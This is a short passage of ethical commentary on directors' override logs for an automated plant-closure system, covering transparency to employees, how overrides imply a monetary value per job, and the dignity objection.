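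An override log does less for employees who want an explanation. It ordinarily records the directors' reasons when they stop a plant closure, but nothing when they let one go ahead. Employees who keep their jobs could therefore read why, while those whose plant closes would find no entry. Recording every decision would fix this only if the company also let employees read the reasons and respond to them.

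A log of overrides can reveal how directors weigh the company's aims, even if nobody has stated it. If directors stop a closure that would gain the company $40,000 for each job lost, but allow a similar one that would gain $70,000, they seem to value a job at between $40,000 and $70,000. The owners could then discuss whether that value is right. But if the system adopts it automatically, the directors' past habits become company policy without anyone deciding that they should.

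Logging overrides does little to answer the dignity objection. A record can prove that a person considered the machinist's circumstances, but it can't make up for it if nobody did. It also doesn't help her much if the company later discovers that the system was wrong about her plant. The correction may save somebody else's job at the next plant, but the company still owes her an apology, compensation and, if there is still time, another look at the decision.
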